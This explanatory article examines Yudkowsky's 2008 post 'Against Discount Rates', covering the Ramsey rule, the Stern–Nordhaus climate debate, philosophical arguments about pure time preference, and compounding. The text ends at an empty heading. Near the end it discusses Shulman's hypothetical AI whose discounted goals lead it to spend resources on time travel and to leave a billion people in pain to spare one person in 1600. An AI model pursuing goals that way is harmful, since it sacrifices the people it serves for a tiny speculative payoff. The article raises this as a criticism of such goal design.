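# "Against Discount Rates": the 2008 case against valuing people less because they live later

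## The post and the kind of discounting it attacks

Discounting is the practice of marking down a future cost or benefit when comparing it with a present one. The discount rate is the yearly markdown, as a percentage. At 5%, a benefit of $105 next year counts the same as $100 today. Cowen explains in *Caring about the Distant Future* that at a rate of zero, the future counts as much as the present. Governments use discount rates to decide whether a railway or a flood barrier is worth its cost. Economists use them to decide how much to spend now on preventing climate damage that will mostly fall on people not yet born. When the effects stretch over a century or more, the choice of rate often determines the answer.

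Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published *Against discount rates* on 21 January 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then wrote with the economist Robin Hanson and others. The post is now on the forum LessWrong, where MinibearRex (2011) reran it in a series of Yudkowsky's old posts. Yudkowsky argues that a benefit or harm does not matter less merely because it comes later. MinibearRex's summary, taken from the LessWrong wiki, is that we shouldn't care less about the future than about the present. This is broader than Yudkowsky's claim, since he accepts several reasons for discounting and objects to only one.

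### What Yudkowsky accepts

Yudkowsky opens the post by distinguishing a discount rate "in our pure preferences" from a "pseudo-discount rate". The second may come from inflation, from the opportunity cost of other investments, or from catastrophes that destroy resources or the people who would have used them. He then asks whether a poor family having clean water in 2008 is literally 5% more important than a similar family having it in 2009.

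Some invented numbers help to show what this question leaves out. Suppose that a charity has $20,000 and that a household pump costs $1,000.

If prices rise by 3% over the year, the pump costs $1,030 in 2009 and the money buys 19 pumps instead of 20. But a working pump is as useful to a family as it was before. In *Discounting* (2026), HM Treasury tells British officials to take inflation out of their figures before discounting them, and warns that adding the inflation rate to the discount rate gives an incorrect result.

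Opportunity cost is what the same resources would have yielded in their best other use. If prices hold steady and the charity can invest at 5%, its $20,000 becomes $21,000, enough for 21 families in 2009. A dollar in 2008 is therefore worth more than a dollar in 2009, which is a good reason to discount dollars but not families. The charity has a reason to wait, because it could then help one more family. Discounting the later families' water at 5% would cancel that reason, since 21 families in 2009 would count as 20.

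The risk of catastrophe is another reason to discount a plan's future benefits. If there is a 1% chance that an earthquake wrecks the pumps before anyone can use them, a plan to supply 20 families with water in 2009 will supply 19.8 on average. The discount reflects the chance that the plan fails, and a family that does get water in 2009 still counts in full.

If prices are steady, investment is ruled out and both deliveries are certain, anyone who still values the water of 2008 above the water of 2009 has a pure time preference. They give less weight to someone's welfare only because it comes later, with risk, wealth and everything else held equal. Yudkowsky rejects this preference and likens it to racial discrimination. He does not object to interest rates, and adds at the end that the post is not an argument against the existence of Treasury bonds.

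Economists have another major reason for discounting that Yudkowsky doesn't list. People in the future will probably be richer, and an extra dollar helps a rich person less than a poor one. This reason doesn't apply to his example, though he doesn't say so, because the family of 2009 is "similar" and so just as poor.

### The Ramsey rule, Stern and Nordhaus

Economists usually set out these reasons in a formula, the Ramsey rule:

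r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption (goods and services, measured in money), δ (delta) is pure time preference, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Eta (η) is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar to someone falls when their consumption rises by 1%. A dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. The product ηg is the part of the yearly discount rate that accounts for future people being richer. A sum V that arrives in t years is worth V/(1 + r)^t today.

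In the water example, g is zero because both families are equally poor, so r equals δ. HM Treasury similarly discounts effects on health and life at 1.5%, rather than its standard 3.5%, because an additional year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. Of that 1.5%, one percentage point allows for catastrophic risk and half a point is pure time preference, which is the only part Yudkowsky's view would remove.

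When Yudkowsky wrote, economists were arguing in public over what numbers to put into the rule. In 2006, Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, had published the Stern Review on the economics of climate change for the British government, which called for large, early cuts in emissions. He used a δ of about 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives an r of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built one of the first models of climate and the economy, replied in 2007 with a δ of about 1.5% and an η of 2. With growth of around 2%, that gives an r of about 5.5%.

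The table applies both rates to $1 million of damage a hundred years from now. The last two rows swap the values of δ and change nothing else.

| Assumptions | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
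| Nordhaus, with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2.0% | 4.1% | $18,000 |

Stern's figure is about 53 times Nordhaus's. Swapping their values of δ changes either figure by a factor of roughly four, and differences in η and g account for the remaining factor of about fourteen. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how rich people will be in a century and how much an extra dollar will benefit them. Someone could fully accept Yudkowsky's thesis and still discount climate damage, in dollars, at 4% a year.

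Journalists at the time sometimes missed this. David Leonhardt of the *New York Times* objected that it makes no sense to spend a dollar on carbon reduction today to avoid a dollar of damage in 2107. The financial writer Felix Salmon pointed out that Stern had never proposed doing so, and Quiggin (2007) agreed in *Discounting the future, yet again*. Even with a δ close to zero, Stern valued that future dollar at about 25 cents.

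The same point complicates a practical claim at the end of Yudkowsky's post, that nobody should compound a 5% discount rate over a century when valuing work against global catastrophes. A zero δ alone does not establish this, because a 5% rate may consist mostly of ηg, as Nordhaus's does. The claim is better supported where the loss is in lives, since the Treasury's reasoning about health applies there and growing wealth is no reason to value those lives less.

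Stern chose a low δ on the ethical ground that a person's welfare counts the same whenever that person lives. He held that the only reason to discount it is that the person may never exist. His 0.1% allowed for the chance that a disaster wipes out humanity, so his pure time preference, in the strict sense, was zero. Yudkowsky takes the same position, including the exception for catastrophes. HM Treasury still partly follows Stern. For projects that run beyond 50 years, it asks officials to repeat the calculation without δ to show how much wealth pure time preference moves from later people to earlier ones. On the Treasury's declining schedule of rates, £1 million in a hundred years is worth about £51,000 today with the half-point δ and £77,000 without it.

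Nordhaus thought economists should not choose δ on ethical grounds alone. He wanted the numbers in the rule, taken together, to match how people actually save and invest, and the real return on capital was several times Stern's 1.4%. If a government accepts climate projects that return 1.4% while other investments return 5.5%, it may leave later generations poorer than if it had chosen the other investments. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a related argument in the comments, saying that a 5% market interest rate is not absurd, since it reflects how people trade off this year against next year for themselves.

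Part of this is just opportunity cost, which Yudkowsky concedes. It is a weak defence of a positive δ, because market returns can at best reveal r, not its components. With growth at 2%, a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 give 5.5%, but so do a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7. Nordhaus knew this, and was defending a high r. In one run of the model, he cut δ to 0.1%, raised η until the results fitted market returns again, and got nearly the same climate policy as before.

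The choice of market also matters. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for HM Treasury, take their benchmark from inflation-linked British government bonds, which yielded about 2% in June 2026. Business investments earn more, partly as a reward for risk. Freeman and Groom warn against taking the Ramsey rule too literally and check its result against bond yields, a survey and the practice of other countries. They report that some views of welfare require δ to be zero, and that good empirical estimates of a positive value are scarce. They still recommend keeping δ at 0.5%, based on the best available evidence and expert opinion. They would drop the Treasury's second calculation, which leaves out δ, and have officials show the undiscounted benefits year by year so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately.

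### The older case against pure time preference

Yudkowsky notes that discounting is an old debate in economics, but he names no one who had already argued for his conclusion. One such person was the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he held that the date at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. He allowed one exception, for the greater uncertainty about how our actions will affect posterity and whether posterity will exist at all. Yudkowsky's allowance for catastrophes is a version of this exception.

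Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher after whom economists named the Ramsey rule, asked in "A Mathematical Theory of Saving" (1928) how much of its income a nation should save. The answer depends on how the nation weighs the enjoyment of later people against that of the people who do the saving. Ramsey weighed them equally, calling the alternative "ethically indefensible" and a product of weak imagination. Because a sum of undiscounted welfare over endless time can be infinite, he assumed a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which the paper calls Bliss, and added up how far each moment falls short of it. Later in the paper he also worked out what happens with a positive discount rate, so economists who now put a positive δ into the Ramsey rule are using a term that he analysed but thought wrong.

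The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave the most thorough treatment before 2008. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he examined six arguments for a social discount rate, the rate a government applies on behalf of everyone. They appeal to democracy, probability, opportunity cost, the greater wealth of our successors, the danger of demanding too much sacrifice, and our special relations to people close to us. Parfit granted that several of these arguments offer good reasons, but he argued that none of the reasons concerns time itself and that a uniform yearly percentage is a poor way to represent any of them.

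The argument from opportunity cost can apply when a policy will injure people later and money can fully compensate them. A sum invested today grows, so the later the injury comes, the less a government needs to set aside now. Compensating for a later injury is cheaper, but the injury is no less bad, and the argument has no force if nobody will pay the compensation. Parfit dealt with sacrifice in a similar way. If there is a limit to what the present generation owes its successors, one should state that limit rather than pretend that their welfare matters less. Most voters may well care less about the further future, and a democratic government may have to respect that, but this doesn't settle whether the voters are right. The same distinction can be made in reply to Nordhaus's appeal to how people save.

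Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen expanded this material in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992), a title very close to Yudkowsky's. They ask the reader to imagine learning at twenty-one that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a constant positive rate, her small pleasure could have outweighed a death some two thousand years later. Yudkowsky uses the same arithmetic in his figures for torture victims a century from now and in the example of burning people alive today to save Giordano Bruno in 1600. By this century, philosophers broadly agreed that pure time preference should be zero, as Mogensen notes in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, while suspecting that they have neglected the case for partiality towards one's own generation.

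Neither the post's central claim nor its concessions were new in 2008, and Parfit had examined one at a time the concessions that Yudkowsky lists in half a sentence. Yudkowsky adds a dilemma that joins two objections. A constant discount rate leads to enormous ratios between the value of present and future people, while any other curve makes a person's rankings reverse as the dates draw nearer, a point the economist Robert Strotz had worked out in the 1950s. The post also includes an argument that Yudkowsky believed to be novel, from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future. An artificial intelligence with a 5% discount rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to attempt time travel, because anything it achieved in the past would count for so much more. Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit had asked how people and governments should weigh the future, and Yudkowsky also asks what happens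 when someone writes a discount rate, or a planning horizon that stops after a thousand years, into the goals of a machine.

In the United Kingdom, HM Treasury's guidance of February 2026 sets a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project, including 0.5% for pure time preference. Freeman and Groom would lower the total to 3% but keep the 0.5% in the calculation. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget notes in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* that it requires agencies to assess regulations at both 3% and 7%. It based these rates on market returns, so they include any impatience savers and investors have but don't state it as a separate figure.

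## Is discounting by date a form of discrimination?

Yudkowsky calls it "pure discrimination" to treat clean water as more important for the family of 2008 than for the family of 2009. His argument has three steps:

1. One person's welfare may count for more than another's only if there is a morally relevant difference between them.
2. The date at which a person lives is not such a difference, any more than race is.
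3. So pure time preference, which weights people's welfare by date alone, is unfair.

Yudkowsky doesn't defend the second step separately, and relies on the comparison with race to make it obvious. The philosopher Simon Caney, whom Mogensen quotes, defends it a little more fully, saying that being born later makes nobody less deserving and nobody's needs less pressing. The economist Kenneth Arrow also found the principle reasonable, though he ended up favouring discounting. Arrow (1995) wrote in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* that a moral judgement may take into account that later people will be richer, but not that they are further away.

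At a pure time preference of 2% a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts half as much as an identical life that starts today. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, call this discriminating by date of birth. Some of the people it disadvantages are already alive. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) calculates that, at 3% with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over fifty counts twice as much as that of their children and four times as much as that of their grandchildren.

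Yudkowsky's charge is that discounting by date is unfair. This doesn't show that people who discount at a steady 5% contradict themselves, since a racist can be consistent too. Most economists consider a discount rate irrational if it is inconsistent, not if it merely differs from zero, as the economists Rizzo and Whitman explain in *Present Bias and Time Preference*. A steady 5% passes that test, but being consistent doesn't answer the charge of unfairness.

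### What people's choices reveal

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. Maxim Lott, a reader of Overcoming Bias, used it in the comments to defend a 5% market interest rate. He argued that more patient people would lend at lower interest rates, so it is not absurd to discount the value of a family's clean water at the rate consumers choose for themselves.

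The rest of Lott's comment weakens this argument. Lott noted that inflation was about 3%, and that lives and drinking water don't inflate as dollars do. Lott attributed the remaining 2% to the inconvenience of having money tied up and the risk of default, adding that an investor in Rome in 1600 had good reason to fear invasion, bankruptcy or fraud over the following centuries. Yudkowsky had already set inflation and catastrophes aside in his first sentence, which another reader cited when someone else raised the risk of not being paid. Lott's figures therefore leave almost nothing that could be pure time preference. Arrow looked for a nearly risk-free market return and found that short-term US Treasury bills had earned about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. Rizzo and Whitman doubt that anyone can isolate pure time preference, because people choosing between now and later always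 know that they may die or that their tastes may change.

Any pure impatience that remains is about people's own lives. In Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019), Cowen argues that this impatience may deserve some respect even if it is irrational. On one version of utilitarianism, what matters is whether people get what they prefer, and they don't have to justify their preferences, such as caring about the New York Knicks. But across generations, different people gain and lose, so discounting would not satisfy any single person's impatience.

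The legal scholar Kysar (2007), in *Discounting . . . on Stilts*, adds that a government that wants to respect people's impatience should start discounting only once the people affected are alive to feel it. The usual method starts today, so it discounts the welfare of someone born in 2100 for decades before that person could feel impatient.

Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people discount because they change, so a dollar next year goes to someone who is only 99% the same person. This may excuse some discounting of one's own future, but it does not excuse valuing the family of 2009 less than the family of 2008, since the later family is no less itself than the earlier one.

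Surveys about other people's lives address the question more directly. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed 3,000 households and found that people gave future lives less weight than present ones. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, asked 401 people about this in several ways and got conflicting answers. The table gives four of them, as Lloyd (2021) reports them in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*.

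| What respondents compared | Result |
|---|---|
| A death from pollution next year and one in 100 years | 64% called them equally bad |
| Saving 300 lives in this generation, or 100 in each of three generations | 80% chose the even spread |
| Saving 100 lives this year, or some larger number in 100 years | The median respondent equated 100 lives now with 324 later |
| Saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years | 54% chose the first, which saves ten fewer people |

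The third result amounts to a discount rate of about 1.2% a year, and anyone who made the majority's choice in the fourth must discount at 0.8% or more. Frederick suspected that such questions lead people to discount. Respondents asked to weigh lives now against more lives later may infer that the later ones count for less, and they may doubt that a programme will save anyone a century from now.

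Lloyd, who defends discounting, offers other explanations for the first two results. A person can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one, and people who choose the even spread may like equality between generations. Both explanations are plausible. But if rewording the question can move the answer from zero to more than 1%, a government can't use the surveys to determine what rate the public holds.

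Experts disagree as well. In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discounting and asked what δ they would recommend. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. The survey did not confirm the broad consensus for a value at or near zero that the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, had reported.

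A later survey, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023), found that philosophers strongly support an overall rate of 2%, as most economists do. Only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. Their support for 2% is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, since a δ of zero, an η of 1 and growth of 2% give that rate.

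### Duties to people who are near in time

Few people would call it discrimination to care more about one's own child than about a stranger. Mogensen uses this kind of partiality against the first step of the argument. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status, and he doesn't expect the rest of the world to put her first. Philosophers call reasons for this kind of partiality agent-relative, because they depend on who is acting. If people today have a similar special relation to those who live nearer to them in time, they could give later people less weight without regarding them as inferior.

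Arrow applied the idea to whole generations. He argued that each generation has obligations to itself as well as to others and need not comply fully with impartial morality. It might give its own welfare full weight and the welfare of all later generations a lower weight. Because that lower weight is the same for every later generation, the argument gives people today no reason to favor the people of 2126 over those of 2226.

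Arrow gave a further argument for discounting at a constant rate. No generation controls what its successors do, and each will favour itself, so how much one generation saves depends on what it expects the next to do with the money. Under Arrow's assumptions, the generations end up saving roughly as they would if everyone applied a constant discount rate. He based a positive δ on this result. But the result describes how generations that favour themselves would behave, and doesn't show that anyone ought to weight people by when they live.

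In the version that Mogensen examines, partiality fades as kinship becomes more distant. Common-sense morality lets us favor our children, nephews and nieces, then allows a little less partiality toward grandchildren, great-grandchildren and each later generation. Date is only a proxy for kinship here, and Mogensen argues that kinship justifies little discounting, because a descendant should never count for less than a stranger who is alive now. To discount people 500 years away at a constant 1.5% a year, we would therefore have to value one of ourselves above 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks would require excessive clan loyalty.

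The argument from kinship also applies only to one's own descendants. Someone in a rich country may have to choose between helping poor countries today and sparing them some warming later, but would be helping strangers either way. The donor in Yudkowsky's example is likewise related to neither family, so kinship gives no reason to put the family of 2008 first.

To get round this problem, Mogensen treats the choice as one made by a group. Suppose two parents can rescue people from drowning only by acting together, and can save only two of three people: one parent's child, the other parent's child and a stranger. Together they have most reason to save their two children, although neither parent alone has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Humanity today, acting jointly on the climate, might similarly have reason to put the next generation ahead of later ones, since the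 next generation are its children. Mogensen leaves open who belongs to this group and whether it counts as an agent. The argument fits joint decisions such as a climate treaty better than a single charity's decision to buy water pumps.

Parfit accepted that partiality may affect how we share out benefits, but he wrote that when we inflict grave harm, "special relations make no moral difference". Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think diverting it is permissible, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if the person on the side track is one's own child. Mogensen also notes that large policies change who is born. People a few centuries from now may owe their existence to our climate policy, and on some accounts the policy can't then have harmed them.

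The trolley case shows that a special relation can strengthen the duty not to harm someone. But a discount on grave harms is justified only if our duty not to harm strangers is weaker when they live later. Parents may refuse to sacrifice their child to save five strangers, but they may not kill a stranger to make their child richer. Emissions that enrich people now and kill people later look more like the second case, so Parfit's limit still holds for the cases that matter most here.

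Lloyd rejects the second step of Yudkowsky's argument. His view, which he calls Robust Temporalism, holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, and sometimes requires us to save the smaller number of people. Because the view doesn't treat time as a stand-in for kinship, it applies to complete strangers.

Lloyd's main example is a woman trapped for life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. The other will destroy a town in seventy years, when it will have 6,000 people. She can disarm only one. Many of the people Lloyd discussed the case with thought she should save the nearer town. He adds that the towns can be very alike, with little social or technical change in between, so it is hard to attribute the intuition to a failure to imagine distant people vividly.

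Even if the intuition is sound, it supports only a very low rate. A discount rate of 0.26% a year is enough to make 6,000 deaths in seventy years count for less than 5,000 this week. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, the woman should choose the first town even if the later one had 14,000 people. The intuition may also arise because nobody else can help the first town in five days, whereas seventy years leaves plenty of time for an evacuation. Lloyd stipulates that all else is equal, but readers may find that hard to keep in mind, as Frederick suspected his respondents did.

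Lloyd also gives a reason why time might matter. At any moment, a person could still influence a certain set of later events, which includes everything that person could have a duty to bring about or prevent. The woman in the bunker shares nearly all of these events with the people who will be living in the first town in five days. She shares fewer with those living in the second town in seventy years, because by then no one will be able to influence what happened in the intervening years. Lloyd suggests that this shared burden is a special relation, like being fellow citizens. Distance in space makes no such difference, since she shares equally much with any two people she could save at the same future date, wherever they live. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also draw on overlapping moral concern, along with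 equality and special duties.

It is unclear why having the same events to worry about should strengthen a duty to rescue. Lloyd says that a full answer would need a theory of which relations create special duties, and that he doesn't yet know how best to define the degree of overlap. He also acknowledges that the argument covers only people who can have duties themselves. Babies can't, so under it the woman would have no stronger duty to a baby in the first town than to one in the second, which is strange for a view on which date always matters.

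### How much must the present save?

Arrow wanted a positive δ because he thought equal treatment would demand too much of the living. In his model, output is always a fixed proportion α of the capital stock, so the return on saving never falls however much people save. The population is constant, the future has no end, and η is constant and greater than 1. With δ at zero, the Ramsey rule becomes α = ηg. If a country saves a share s of its income, its capital and consumption both grow by sα a year, so g = sα. Putting the two together gives:

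s = 1/η

Arrow cited estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, which means saving two thirds of income or more. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation. Ramsey had remarked in 1928 that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow concluded that δ must be positive, and very tentatively suggested about 1%.

In Arrow's own model, however, a δ of 1% doesn't help much. With a positive δ, the formula becomes s = (1 − δ/α)/η. The table uses a return of 5%.

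| η | Share of income saved, δ = 0 | Share of income saved, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 33% | 27% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |

If η is 1.5, δ must be about 3.1%, three times what Arrow proposed, to bring saving down to a quarter of income. A higher η has the same effect without discounting anyone for living later. It reflects the view that poorer people should not make large sacrifices for richer ones, whenever they live. But at an η of 4, a dollar does only a sixteenth as much good for someone twice as rich, so anyone who accepts that figure should also favour very large transfers from rich to poor today.

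The model exaggerates the burden because it assumes that people grow richer only by saving. In reality, new technology would make later generations richer even if the present generation saved less. Chichilnisky and colleagues also briefly discuss technical progress in connection with Arrow's argument.

Parfit replies most directly that if there is a limit to what the present owes, one should state that limit. Impartial morality already seems to demand a great deal of rich people on behalf of poor people alive today. Those who find the demand excessive usually say that nobody has to give up so much, not that a poor person's welfare counts for less. The far future makes the problem larger because, as Mogensen (2021) argues in *Moral demands and the far future*, utilitarianism seems to put improving it ahead of helping people who are badly off now. But a limit on sacrifice works the same way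 however many people stand to gain. Arrow came close to proposing such a limit when he wrote that full compliance with impartial morality isn't always obligatory.

Under such a limit, people today might keep three quarters of their income and still give equal weight to the people of 2100 and 2200 when investing the rest. With a positive δ, they would favour the people of 2100, even though treating the two groups equally would not require people today to give up any more income.

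## What a constant rate implies, forwards and backwards

Yudkowsky's charge of unfairness applies to any positive discount rate, however small, but his other arguments depend on compounding. A discount that looks modest over one year becomes enormous over centuries, and he expects readers to reject the results.

"Against Discount Rates" illustrates discounting by multiplying value by 0.95 for each year of delay. After a century, about 0.6% of the original value remains, so sparing one person torture today would be worth letting 168 people suffer it in a hundred years. After 4,490 years, one person today outweighs a googol of people (1 followed by 100 zeros). Economists usually divide by 1.05 instead, which discounts slightly less and gives 131 people after a century.

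The choice of 5% matters more. That rate is common for overall discounting but very high for pure time preference, which Nordhaus set at 1.5% and HM Treasury sets at 0.5%.

| Pure time preference | People in 100 years who together count as much as one today | Years until one person today counts as much as a googol |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 131 | 4,720 |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 15,500 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 46,200 |

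Any constant discount rate above zero eventually values one person today as much as a googol future people, though a lower rate takes longer to get there. At 0.5%, the ratio is 1.6 after a century, which may be unfair but is hard to dismiss as absurd. It reaches 168 after about 1,000 years and a billion after about 4,200.

The LessWrong post *Rationalists don’t care about the future* argues that people can dislike the result of the sum and still discount exponentially, and that their feeling of caring about the future is weak evidence of what they really value. This is a fair point about psychology, but Yudkowsky is also arguing about what people ought to value. For that question, a firm judgement about a particular case is at least as good a starting point as a formula.

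### The compounding of money

Money can grow at 5% a year, which may make a 5% discount rate seem reasonable. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that a person saved in 1600 would have added to production, and that the gains would have compounded ever since and saved thousands of others. That is a good reason to value the rescue for its effects, but not to think that the suffering itself mattered more in 1600.

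Hanson's *Parable of the Multiplier Hole* is about this second kind of compounding. Hanson imagines a hole in space that leads to another Earth, with people much like us. Small items can pass through from our side, and a gold coin tossed in comes out as a million. In one variation, the hole works only one time in a thousand, but then multiplies a thousand times as much. In another, we can't see the people on the far side but have good reason to think they are there. Hanson argues that interest gives us similar leverage over the distant future.

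His example is Benjamin Franklin, who left £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston, to be invested for 200 years. Franklin was responding to a French author who had mocked American optimism in 1785 with a story about a man who left money to grow for 500 years before it went to charity. Franklin died in 1790, and by 1990 the two funds had reached $2.3 million and $5 million. After inflation, they had grown 35-fold and 76-fold, or by 1.8% and 2.2% a year.

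As with the water pumps, this growth was a reason to wait, but discounting later people weakens that reason. At a pure time preference of 5%, one Bostonian of 1790 counts as much as 17,300 Bostonians of 1990, so even 76-fold growth could not justify Franklin's delay in spending the money.

Hanson wondered why nobody had copied Franklin, and he argued the point further in a reply to Yudkowsky. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, a later LessWrong post, quotes him as saying that very distant times are "ridiculously easy to help via investment". At 2% a year, money grows by a factor of more than a googol in 12,000 years, even after allowing for a 999 in 1,000 chance that it never reaches anyone. Hanson concluded that people who aren't eager to invest this way cannot care at all about the far future.

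Another explanation is that a fund is unlikely to last. A commenter on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* cited an estimate that 99% of institutions die in any given century. A fund would then have a chance of about 1 in 10^240 of lasting 12,000 years, which makes even a googol-fold return worthless. The commenter also noted that very few of the many thousands of waqfs, perpetual charities in the Islamic world, survive. Donors may also expect later people to be richer. If consumption per person grows by 1.8% a year and η is 1, investing money at 1.8% for two centuries does no more good than spending it now. Even if Hanson is right that nobody cares, that doesn't mean nobody should care.

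### Does a discounter have to favour the past?

Yudkowsky also applies the formula to the past. In 1600 the Roman Inquisition burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno at the stake. Yudkowsky writes that if you wouldn't burn 1,226,786,652 people alive today to save him, you don't have a 5% discount rate in your pure preferences. The number is 1 divided by 0.95^408, for the 408 years from 1600 to 2008. (An earlier version put it above twelve billion, until a reader caught an extra digit.) Using 1.05^408 instead gives 442 million. At the Treasury's 0.5% rate, the number is about eight.

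Refusing this trade proves less than Yudkowsky suggests. Many people wouldn't burn one stranger to save several others, regardless of when any of them lived. It would be fairer to ask which of the two disasters people would rather prevent. Bruno's fame is also a distraction, and one reader found the example compelling only after imagining saving a random peasant from pneumonia instead.

The argument also has an unstated premise that anyone who gives later people less weight must give earlier people more. This follows if the weights depend on calendar dates, with every year in history counting 5% less than the year before, but not if discounting starts at the present. Someone can value 2010 below 2009 and 2009 below 2008, yet give the people of 1600 the same weight as people today, or less.

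The philosopher Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, illustrates the difference with a man called Garfield who objects to pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday, and he is relieved to learn that a painful childhood accident happened on a Tuesday. He cares which day pain falls on, wherever that day lies in relation to the present. Most people instead care how near events are and whether they are past or future, so they want pleasures soon and their suffering behind them.

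People commonly want their own pain to be in the past rather than the future. A person who applied a 5% discount rate to every date in history would want the opposite, because an operation last year would count for more than the same operation next year. The common preference therefore suggests that few people discount in the way the Bruno example requires. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, treats discounting the future and discounting the past as two separate preferences. How people feel about their own pain is only limited evidence about Bruno, however, because they may not feel the same way about other people's pain. Podgorski leaves other people's pain aside for that reason.

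Hanson argued in the comments that we already show how little we care about our ancestors. We would need a time machine to give the dead better experiences, but many of them wanted to be remembered and revered, and we mostly don't do that although we could. This too suggests that people don't give the past extra weight, but it is weaker evidence about how they weigh past suffering. Someone may think that Bruno's pain mattered as much as anyone's and still see little point in granting the wishes of the dead, who will never know.

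Another critic of Yudkowsky might say that preferences about the past are meaningless because nobody can act on them. Hanson (2000) faced this objection in an email discussion after asking how much people would pay to send their younger selves a dollar by time machine. He answered that time machines are not logically impossible, so the question makes sense.

Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate report that people discount both past and future outcomes by their distance in time. People often prefer a future payoff to an equally distant past one, but this preference can reverse when the payoffs are small or the distance is large. In *Backward Discounting* (2017), Ray, Vellodi and Wang model a person who discounts in both directions from the present, and who would therefore value Bruno far less than someone alive today.

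Discounting the past as well as the future avoids the problem in Yudkowsky's example, but it leads to regret. Suppose both rates are 5% a year. In 2008, a person gives an experience that year a weight of 1 and an experience in 2018 a weight of 0.61. In 2018, they give the two experiences the opposite weights and wish they had saved more.

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The Social Discount Rate*, show that basing the social discount rate on market interest rates respects people's preferences only if those preferences, including preferences about past choices, stay the same as time passes. Otherwise, a woman of seventy may wish she had saved more at forty, but market rates reflected only what she wanted at forty. They conclude that, under conditions they consider more reasonable, governments should be more patient than private citizens. The best response to the Bruno example therefore weakens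 one of the main arguments for a high rate, though it doesn't reduce the rate to zero.

It also makes discounting harder to defend as a claim about how much people matter. If clean water for a family in 2008 is really more important than clean water for a similar family in 2018, that should still be true when someone compares them in 2018. A defender can instead argue from partiality, saying that the rate measures how close those families are to whoever is choosing.

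### Shulman's time-travelling AI

Shulman's argument applies the same arithmetic to an AI that multiplies value by 0.95 a year across all dates and maximises expected value, which is the value of each outcome times its probability. For this AI, a benefit in 1600 counts 1.2 billion times as much as the same benefit in 2008, so a one-in-a-billion chance of providing it beats a certain benefit now. For a benefit a thousand years back, the multiplier is about 10^22. The AI therefore has an incentive to pour resources into time travel, perhaps by hunting for wormholes that open in the past.

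One reader replied that the AI wouldn't bother searching if it knew that the search was hopeless, or if it had anything else useful to do, because an agent that discounts has no time to waste. The second reason is wrong. A benefit in 1600 is worth the same to this AI whenever the time machine departs, so the AI has time for a search that takes centuries.

A better objection is that an extra hour of research may barely raise the chance of success, and won't raise it at all if physics rules out travel into the past. But the AI would have to be extraordinarily confident that physics rules it out, since even one chance in 10^22 is enough to make a benefit a thousand years ago competitive with a certain benefit today. It is safer to deny that the AI gives the past extra weight. If its discounting starts at the present and treats all earlier years alike, it gains nothing by aiming for 1600.

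An AI with a discount rate of zero, which values all dates equally, might still want to travel back to 1600 to invest money, because at 2% a year the money would have grown about 3,200-fold by 2008. One reader asked whether such an AI would spend everything on trying to leave the universe before it froze, in the hope of an infinite future. This is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff outweighs every other consideration. Discounting the future can prevent some versions of it.

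Shulman's argument is therefore partly an objection to maximising expected value without limit, but it also shows a fault specific to discounting. The AI that tries to outlive the universe is at least pursuing something vast, whereas Shulman's AI, given a working time machine, would leave a billion people in pain today to spare one person the same pain in 1600.

### Curves that are not exponential

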